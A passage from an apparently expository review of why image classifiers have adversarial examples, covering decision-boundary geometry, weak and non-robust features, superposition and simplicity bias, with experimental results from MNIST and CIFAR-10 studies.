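If the steepness comes from leftover initial weights, shrinking those weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that when the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the off-manifold slope is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, with the same high probability. The standard choice is $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$. Reducing $\beta$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ lowers the slope to at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 784$. At that slope, an input with $N(x_0) = 3$ would have to move 84 units, three times its own length, to reach the boundary.

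Weight decay has a similar effect. It multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The training loss can counteract this shrinkage within the subspace, but not in off-manifold directions. After $T$ steps, the weight components in those directions are $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times their initial size. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, they fall to 37% of their initial size after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 50,000.

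Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They trained a three-layer network several times, dividing the first layer's initial weights by a different factor each time, and searched for the smallest change that flipped the classification of each of 200 inputs. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary both for changes outside those 32 dimensions and for unrestricted changes. They had almost no effect on the distance for changes within the 32 dimensions, so weights left over from initialization cannot explain every nearby error.

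Real images lie only approximately in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 dimensions capture 95% of the variance in MNIST and 216 capture 95% in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% in the other dimensions. Training still changes the weights, though slowly, in directions where the data vary only slightly. The steepness there can therefore come from what the network learned as well as from what it never learned.

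### Tilted and dimpled boundaries

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed an account called boundary tilting in 2016, which they analysed for linear classifiers. Suppose one class lies at $(1, 0)$ and the other at $(-1, 0)$, and the classifier's score is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + t x_2.$$

The second coordinate is zero for all the data, so the classifier is right on the data for every $t$. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, and changing $t$ rotates it. A step of length $1/t$ along the second axis from $(1, 0)$ reaches the boundary. At $t = 10$ that distance is 0.1, even though the boundary is straight and the classes are 2 units apart.

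The tilt could come from a leftover initial weight or from accidental patterns in the training data. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) calculates the accidental tilt for a linear classifier that starts at zero and takes one gradient step. In the data, one coordinate equals $\epsilon$ times the label and the others are noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $N$ examples, the weight on the useful coordinate is $N\epsilon$, while the weight on each noise coordinate is random with a typical size of $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The tilt per noise direction is therefore about $\sigma/(\epsilon\sqrt{N})$. More data reduces this tilt but does not change a leftover weight in a direction where the data never vary.

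In the dimpled manifold account, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021, the boundary clings to the training manifold and bends to put each example on the correct side. A simple score with this property is

$$g(s, h) = \sin s + 10h,$$

where $s$ is the position along the manifold and $h$ the distance off it. On the manifold $h$ is zero, and the sign of $\sin s$ gives the class. The boundary is the curve $h = -\tfrac{1}{10}\sin s$, which is never more than 0.1 from the data. With the tilted line, a data point at $x_1 = 5$ would be five times as far from the boundary as one at $x_1 = 1$, when measured along the second axis. The dimpled boundary stays close to every point, however far along the manifold it lies.

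Melamed and colleagues describe their theorems as continuing this line of work for flat manifolds and leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Errors among the data themselves

Both accounts put the nearby errors off the training manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found nearby errors on the manifold itself in very simple data. One class was a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other was a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new points.

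They then searched for errors by moving points in the direction that most increased the loss, while keeping each point on its own sphere. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

An inequality about areas on spheres explains how errors can be so rare and so close. Of all error regions with a given area, the one that stays farthest from the rest of the sphere on average is a cap around a pole. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to the equator, so even a cap with little area reaches almost that far. For any classifier that is right on a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

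$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions this gives 0.10 for 99% accuracy and 0.21 for 99.9999%. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance. Three networks of very different sizes came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as their accuracy allowed.

A second network shows how a classifier can be accurate and badly shaped at once. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its boundary is an ellipsoid:

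$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are rotated input coordinates. It classifies both spheres perfectly only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million samples, yet well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. A typical point has a small component along every axis, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. A point that lies mostly along one bad axis is misclassified, but random sampling almost never produces one.

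The limit does not explain why errors on real images are so close to those images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained about 1% of MNIST digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to its nearest error was only 1.3. MNIST geometry would allow errors of that frequency to be much farther away, so other causes, such as leftover weights, may contribute.

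### Distances and curvature around real images

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions around an image reach the boundary within a short distance. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for the shortest change that altered the predicted class, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually orthogonal directions. Every changed image had to have valid pixel values.

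The table gives the accuracy of two networks after moving each image a fixed distance along its own first or tenth direction. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training with a robustness radius of 0.5. Their accuracies on the original images were 95.3% and 90.8%, respectively.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
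|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.25, spread evenly, alters each value by about one brightness level out of 256. The ordinary network misclassified most images after a change of this length, even along the tenth direction.

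The distance grew most over the first few directions, then slowly up to the fiftieth. Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random directions within each image's set. The boundary was usually close between the measured directions too, though in some images it was much farther away. They conclude that misclassified inputs fill large connected regions near an image, which contradicts earlier suggestions that these inputs lie in isolated pockets or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

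The fifty short directions also show that the boundary bends around the image or consists of many pieces. If a single flat surface separated the image's class from each of the nine others, the search could find at most nine directions, because every direction left after those nine would run parallel to all nine surfaces and never meet them.

To measure the bending, Paiton and colleagues computed principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface curves in each of a set of perpendicular directions. This calculation requires smooth scores, so they trained networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. They used 50 images, with ten directions for each. Mean curvature was higher at boundary points between an image and an adversarial example than at points between two test images. It was also higher within the directions found by the search than within random ones. At every boundary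 point, the surface curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, especially near them. The flattening was smaller in random directions. Adversarial training also tended to increase the number of different classes near an image. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the choice between ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70.

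These distances are upper limits, because the optimiser may miss a shorter route. Paiton and colleagues also excluded random directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range (up to 60% of them for the ordinary network), and they trained only one CIFAR-10 network of each type. On MNIST the boundary was much farther away, and for more than 95% of images the search found fewer than 30 directions. Black pixels cannot get darker, nor white ones brighter, so there is less room for valid changes to a digit than to a photograph.

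### Directions in which networks are insensitive

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that networks create boundaries only in directions that help to distinguish the training classes and are nearly insensitive to the rest. In one test, they trained a network with ten hidden layers on points in 100 dimensions. One direction determined the class, and the other 99 contained noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then measured how far points had to move for the network to change their predicted class.

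The median distance was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 using all 99 noise directions together, and 102 within three randomly chosen noise directions. The noise in a whole data point typically has a length of about 10, so the network was somewhat sensitive to noise, but only an unusually large change in it could alter the classification.

A real image can be divided into patterns of different spatial frequency, where low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies describe fine detail. For MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low-frequency directions and distant along high-frequency ones. Swapping the frequencies in the training images largely swapped the distances too, so the distances depended on the data and not only on the architecture. For CIFAR-10, the distances were similar at all frequencies.

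The noise experiment is consistent with the theorems of Melamed and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of direction. Training points of both classes vary widely in the noise directions, which is direct evidence that those directions are irrelevant to the class. The training data provide no such evidence about the off-manifold directions, because the points do not vary in them.

Leftover weights alone don't easily explain another experiment, in which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10's training images, leaving those directions empty. A network trained on the filtered images became nearly insensitive to high frequencies, whereas leftover weights should have kept it randomly sensitive to them. Its accuracy on the original images was still 89.7%, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the originals. A network that had already learned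 to use high frequencies also lost its boundaries in those directions after a few more epochs on the filtered images.

The networks were trained with weight decay and were convolutional, and either feature could account for this. Weight decay shrinks unused weights. With the reported settings, it would shrink them by a factor of more than 10,000 over a full training run, according to the formula for a fully connected layer. In a convolutional network, the first layer applies small filters to patches of the image, so each update to the filters combines patches rather than whole images. A small patch of a blurred image still varies in most of the ways a patch can, which leaves few filter weights, if any, without a training signal. Convolution fits the retrained network better as an explanation, because weight decay has little time to act in a few epochs at a low learning rate. Training on the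 filtered images without weight decay would separate the two effects.

The CIFAR-10 measurements by Paiton and colleagues are compatible with a network that is very sensitive in the 50 directions they tested but barely sensitive in most others. Those 50 are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available, and the optimiser selected them because the boundary was close in those directions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also show that a boundary can be irregular in a direction the data do cover. They trained a network on classes that could be separated along either of two directions. The classes were a small offset apart along the first, where a single straight cut was enough, and alternated in 12 widely spaced bands along the second. When the offset was below 0.2, the network separated the bands with a boundary made of many parallel pieces and was almost insensitive to the first direction. When the offset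 was above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the straight cut. Both solutions reached 100% test accuracy, so accuracy did not distinguish the two boundaries.

### From steepness near the data to confidence far away

A steep score gives high confidence only if it keeps rising. Suppose that, at a distance $h$ beyond the boundary, the lead of the predicted class is

$$g(h) = 2\max(0,h) - 2\max(0,h-1).$$

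The score rises by 2 over the first unit and then stays level, so the confidence never exceeds 88%. The flat boundary in the previous section had a quarter of this slope but reached 99.99% because its score kept rising.

An irregular boundary can keep confidence low. The predicted class's lead falls to zero each time an input crosses the boundary. If crossings are 0.2 apart along some line, no point between them is more than 0.1 from a crossing, so the lead would need a slope of at least 46 to reach 99% confidence. A boundary that twists through a region therefore makes the predicted class unreliable there, but the network may also report low confidence in it.

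The ellipsoid in the spheres experiment is a badly shaped boundary near the data, but the network can still classify distant points correctly. Along an axis where $\alpha_i = 0.3$, a point on the outer sphere gives $0.3 \times 1.3^2 = 0.51$, which is below 1, so the network assigns it to the inner sphere. At a distance of 2 from the centre, the value is 1.2 and the network switches to the outer class. If all the coefficients are positive, its confidence in that class approaches 1 as distance increases in any direction, as it should for points far outside both spheres.

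By contrast, the ReLU network trained on the same spheres confidently assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere. This is direct evidence of confident errors away from the data, but Gilmer and colleagues found the points by looking along a direction produced by their search for errors. In a plane through two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle.

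The difference between chosen and random directions also appears in the setting of Melamed and colleagues. Let $v$ be an off-manifold direction of length 1. Because their network has no offsets, $N(x_0 + rv)/r$ approaches $N(v)$ as the distance $r$ grows. $N(v)$ depends only on the off-manifold parts of the weights, which training never changed. The random initial weights therefore determine which class the network eventually predicts with near-certainty in that direction.

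For a random $v$, however, $N(v)$ typically has size $1/\sqrt{2d}$, or 0.025 for $d = 784$, compared with 0.69 for the steepest off-manifold direction at a data point. In a random direction, confidence would reach 99% about 180 units from the boundary, more than six times the length of a typical input. Smaller initial weights or weight decay would increase that distance, but confidence would still eventually grow.

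The same calculation applies to a digit with grey corners. Adding an even grey of 0.2 to 100 pixels that are always black is a step of length 2, and it typically changes $N$ by about 0.05. A step of the same length changes $N$ by about 0.36 if the grey goes only on the pixels that move $N$ in the desired direction, in proportion to their effect. The leftover weights make the network much more sensitive to a pattern chosen to match them than to an ordinary change in the same pixels.

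Steepness near the digits does not establish that a digit classifier will be confident about a photograph of a shirt, because the photograph is not chosen to match the classifier's weights. Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary, not the network's confidence beyond it, so their measurements do not settle the question either.

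## How many weakly correlated features add up to a confident error

Weights left over from initialization make a network's output change steeply in directions unrelated to the class. Training can also make the output change steeply along directions in which the data vary and weakly predict the class. A classifier that adds up thousands of these weak predictors can be almost always right, and justifiably confident, on familiar inputs. If something shifts all of them together toward the wrong class, the classifier makes an error with the same confidence.

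### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, study a simple model of this. The label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ values:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

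The first value is a strong feature. The other $d$ values are weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, and are independent of one another given the label.

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, so it is nearly useless on its own.

Together, the weak features are better than the strong one. The log-odds of a class are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other class, and in a two-class network they equal the gap between the logits. By Bayes' rule, a weak feature with value $x_i$ contributes

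$$\frac{(x_i+\eta)^2 - (x_i-\eta)^2}{2} = 2\eta x_i$$

to the log-odds of class 1. Because the features are independent given the label, their contributions add up to $2\eta$ times their sum, or $0.06 \sum x_i$. For inputs from class 1, the sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so the log-odds average 18 with a standard deviation of 6. They have the right sign for 99.87% of inputs. The strong feature contributes only $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ in one direction or the other.

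At log-odds of 18, the other class has a probability of about 1 in 66 million. A classifier that used these log-odds would be perfectly calibrated on inputs from this model.

### Small shifts that all point the same way

Suppose we subtract 0.06, or 6% of a standard deviation, from every weak feature of an input from class 1. Each weak feature then has a mean of $-0.03$, the same as for class $-1$, and the average log-odds from these features go from $+18$ to $-18$. Even when the strong feature indicates the correct class, the total is about $-15$, which is more than 99.9999% confidence in the wrong class.

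The changes do damage because they all push the log-odds in the same direction. If each feature moved by 0.06 up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the log-odds would typically move by 0.36 instead of 36.

A shared shift can happen without an attacker, for example if a new camera adds 0.1 to every weak feature, whatever it photographs. The sum then rises by 1,000 and the log-odds by 60. The average log-odds are now 78 for class 1 and 42 for class $-1$, so the classifier assigns every object to class 1 with near-certainty.

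An object that belongs to neither class might have weak features with a mean of zero. Without the camera's shift, the log-odds from those features would average zero with a standard deviation of 6. The classifier's confidence would then exceed 99% for 44% of such objects, compared with 98.7% of familiar inputs. With the shift, it would exceed 99% for practically all of these unfamiliar objects.

Adding up the contributions is right only if each feature is a separate piece of evidence, as it is in the training data. The camera's shift breaks this independence, so the sum counts a single event 10,000 times.

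Suppose instead that the training data had come from many cameras, whose shifts averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the sum would be 101 times larger, because each camera's shift affects all the features together and does not cancel when they are added. The correct log-odds would be 101 times smaller, averaging 0.18, and the weak features together would give the right label only 62% of the time. Adding more features with the same shared error would hardly help. Training data from one camera do not contain this error, so a classifier trained on them does not learn to give the sum less weight.

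### The trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues use the model to prove a limit on every possible classifier. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on unchanged inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may change each value of the input by up to $\epsilon$. Their Theorem 2.1 states that if a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, and $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$, then its robust accuracy is at most

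$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

To derive the 19% limit, suppose the attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label and leaves the strong feature alone. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the attacked input then looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It classifies the attacked inputs correctly only when it misclassifies the ordinary inputs that look the same. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, because errors on other ordinary inputs would raise it less.

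A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which meets the bound exactly. More training data would not remove the trade-off, because the theorem holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Ordinary training also produces a fragile classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear support vector machine that minimises its usual loss has more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$.

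In the model, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Real data may allow one, but Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks might still rely on fragile features. They looked for this behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST, where a pixel's correlation with the label is easy to measure. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels. Training on only the better-correlated pixels made it more robust, and adding the others raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its robustness. With limited data, some of the weak correlations could also be due to chance in the training sample.

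### Learning from the changes alone

The features in deep networks are not single pixels, so testing whether a network relies on fragile ones requires a different method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of $y f(x)$. Its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value of $y f(x+\delta)$ that an attacker can produce with a small change $\delta$. A non-robust feature is useful on unchanged inputs, but its robust usefulness is zero or negative.

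A non-robust feature can be highly predictive. In the example above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 if the attacker can change each value by 0.06. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to $-0.95$ under the same attack.

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain information about real classes. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and chose a target class for each training image. They then searched for a small change that made the network classify the image as the target class, and labelled the changed image with that class. On CIFAR-10, the changes had a length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness levels out of 256 per colour value if spread evenly. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person.

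They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes such as dog and bird.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
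|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. In that training set, every image that looks like a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify nearly every ordinary test image. But the CIFAR-10 network classified 43.7% of them correctly and gave the next class, such as "deer" for a cat, on only 16.2%. It had mostly learned the features that the changes share with real images of the target class.

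When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, the result reversed. The new network classified 5.8% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. Small changes rarely alter the output of an adversarially trained network, so changes made using one add little information about the target class to the images.

A new network would learn nothing about real images from changes that exploited only another network's random initial weights. This result therefore also implies that the changes made with the ordinary ResNet-50 must have contained features it had learned.

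### Removing the non-robust features

The second experiment tests whether ordinary training produces a robust network on data without non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new version of each CIFAR-10 training image $x$. They started from another training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those of $x$. They then gave the new image the label of $x$. Features that the adversarially trained network did not use should mostly keep their values from the random starting image, so they should no longer predict the label.

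They called the result a robust dataset. As a control, they used an ordinarily trained network to build a non-robust dataset in the same way. The table below shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with accuracy under attack in the last two columns.

| Training | No change | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
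| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. Much of the robustness was still missing, partly because the test images had not gone through the same process. When the test images were also processed, a network trained on a robust dataset reached 62.5% accuracy under the same attack.

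The robustness came indirectly from adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network was used to construct the images. But the images did not simply encode that network's weights, since networks with other architectures gave the same results.

Neither experiment shows what the non-robust features are made of. They might be sums of many weak features, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model, or a few faint patterns that each predict the class well. The experiments also measure accuracy, not confidence, so they support the claim that networks use fragile features more directly than the claim that the errors are confident.

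### Objections and replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects other researchers' comments on these experiments. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling result with their own code. The disagreement was mostly about what the result meant.

Goh's comment *Robust Feature Leakage* proposed another way for a network to learn from the randomly relabelled images. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but moving it by 0.1 towards each target creates a new correlation of 0.1. A network could learn from this correlation without using any non-robust feature. Goh found that the effect contributed a little to the result with random targets, but found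 no evidence that it affected the version with consistently swapped labels. In that version, the same feature would have a correlation of $-0.9$ with the new label and would lead the network to the wrong answer.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also proposes two kinds of non-robust feature. The first is a "contaminated" feature, which combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. It fits the formal definition, but its predictive part is robust. The original researchers' reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), points out that contaminated features cannot explain the next-class result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label. The second kind is an "ensemble" of features. The average of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model is an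 example.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. He altered images in ways that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing that worked on real images. He also showed that label noise or overfitting can produce adversarial examples even when the data contains no non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both findings. They said they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause, only that fixing flaws like label noise and overfitting would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

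Another commenter, Eric Wallace, argued that the relabelling result was one case of a broader effect. He trained new networks on an existing network's mistakes, or on the labels it gave to images from an unrelated dataset, and the new networks also did well on real test images. Any set of labels from a trained network may therefore pass on some of what it has learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that this supports their view. If a network labels green images "frog", a new network can learn from those labels only because green backgrounds help to identify frogs. Similarly, a network can learn to classify real images from adversarial changes only if those changes contain something that predicts real classes.

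### Whether the features transfer

If networks learn the same fragile features from the same data, a change that fools one should often fool another. This follows from Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which shifting every weak feature against the label harms any classifier that relies on their sum. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned more from the next-class training set were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50. Nakkiran constructed changes that neither transferred to other networks nor taught a new network anything, which fits the same pattern.

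Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a limit to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. The networks in the earlier tests all learned from labels. Li and colleagues also trained networks without labels, using three methods: contrastive learning, which matches altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove added noise. They then used a linear classifier to predict the class from each network's internal representation.

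They trained these networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, built using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, and divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on the original images. The worst ratio across all methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

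Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method, but the evidence is mixed. Representing a pattern only two brightness levels deep does little to help a network fill in missing patches, even if the pattern predicts the class. Poor transfer therefore shows that the pattern's usefulness depends on what the network learns to do, not that the pattern is uninformative. This matters less for confident errors, because most image classifiers learn from labels and can rely on such patterns whether or not other methods would find them.

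Li and colleagues also retested the robust dataset with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. With changes of length up to 0.5, a network trained on labels from their version of the dataset kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. When each pixel value could instead change by up to 4/255, accuracy was much lower for some training methods, as low as 0.23%. Robust features alone were therefore not enough to make a network reliably robust.

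### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation places the problem in how a network stores features. A layer with $m$ units can represent more than $m$ features by giving each one its own direction in the space of unit activities, an arrangement called superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

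$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because only a few features are active at once. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, half positively and half negatively. If an image activates 20 of them at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically total about 0.22. If an attacker changes all 1,000 by only 0.05, each in the direction that raises feature $j$, the total is 2.5. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same contrast between typical and adversarial interference.

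The arithmetic is the same as in Tsipras and colleagues' model, where many small contributions matter only if they share a sign. But the weak features in that model provide evidence about the label, whereas an interfering feature may be unrelated to the class and affect its score only because of the feature's position in the network's representation space.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested this in a small linear network. Each input value counted as evidence for one class, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence, so the researchers could compute it for any altered input. The network had to pass information about $k$ classes through a layer of $m$ units. When $m$ equalled $k$, the class directions were at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When $m$ was smaller, the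 class directions overlapped, and attacks succeeded. The attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions.

The overlaps also determined whether attacks transferred from one network to another. When the input values were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

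The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and tested how well the overlap between class directions predicted each attack's effect on the classes it did not involve. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two units in that layer and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have far more than ten units in the layer before the output and are still easy to fool, so this overlap probably doesn't explain most of their errors. Overlap in earlier layers might, but it is harder to measure.

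Strong weight decay can restore the overlap. In transformers without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore shrink leftover weights while crowding the learned features into fewer dimensions. However, the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how easily they succeed.

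Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the broader claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per unit, and adversarial training reduced that number. They could not control superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they studied ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. Adversarial images from a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would be expected to cause such an increase, but an autoencoder might also need more features to describe any unusual activity. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their evidence does not establish how much superposition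 contributes in real networks.

They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, suggesting that adversarial changes weakly activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right. This would explain how a new network could learn from the changes, but they did not test the explanation.

Both superposition studies tested deliberate attacks, in which the attacker chooses the sign of every contribution. An unfamiliar photograph might activate 100 unrelated features instead of 20, but if their contributions had random signs, the interference in the example above would rise only from 0.22 to about 0.5. Without an attacker, a large error would require most of the contributions to share a sign, as they did with the new camera.

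## Why training relies on spurious features, and the effect on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that relies heavily on one misleading feature can make a confident error even if its many small contributions don't share a sign. Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The animal's shape would be enough to label every photograph correctly, so it isn't obvious why training should make a classifier use the background.

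### A preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this choice with data in which several features each determine the class. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, each input had 50 values. The first was between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between $-1$ and $-0.1$ for the other, so a boundary needed only one piece. In each of the other 49, called slab features, the classes alternated over five bands, so a boundary needed four pieces.

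Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by replacing some of an input's values with those of another random example. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the simple feature's value, but predictions didn't change when they replaced all 49 slab values. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a network with 2,000 hidden units used one simple feature and none of the 249 slab features. When the simple feature was removed, networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

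The networks relied on the simple feature even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each slab feature always predicted it correctly. The networks still used only the simple feature, and their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%.

Shah and colleagues also built images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. A network that used both parts should become less confident when a 0 appears above a truck, but swapping the photographs left the distribution of these networks' logits essentially unchanged, so they stayed about as confident as before.

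### Where the preference comes from

Shah and colleagues prove that the preference arises in a simpler dataset, where a short calculation shows how it begins. The label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, and the first input value equals $y$. The second value is 0 for one class, and for the other it is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The remaining values are noise.

The first gradient step moves a hidden unit's weights along the average of $yx$ over the examples that turn the unit on. When the input has many noise values, they mostly determine which examples those are. The product $y x_1$ is always 1, so these examples all push the first weight in the same direction. The second weight hardly moves, because the products $y x_2$ average zero. Once the first value separates the classes, the loss is small and little gradient remains for learning the second.

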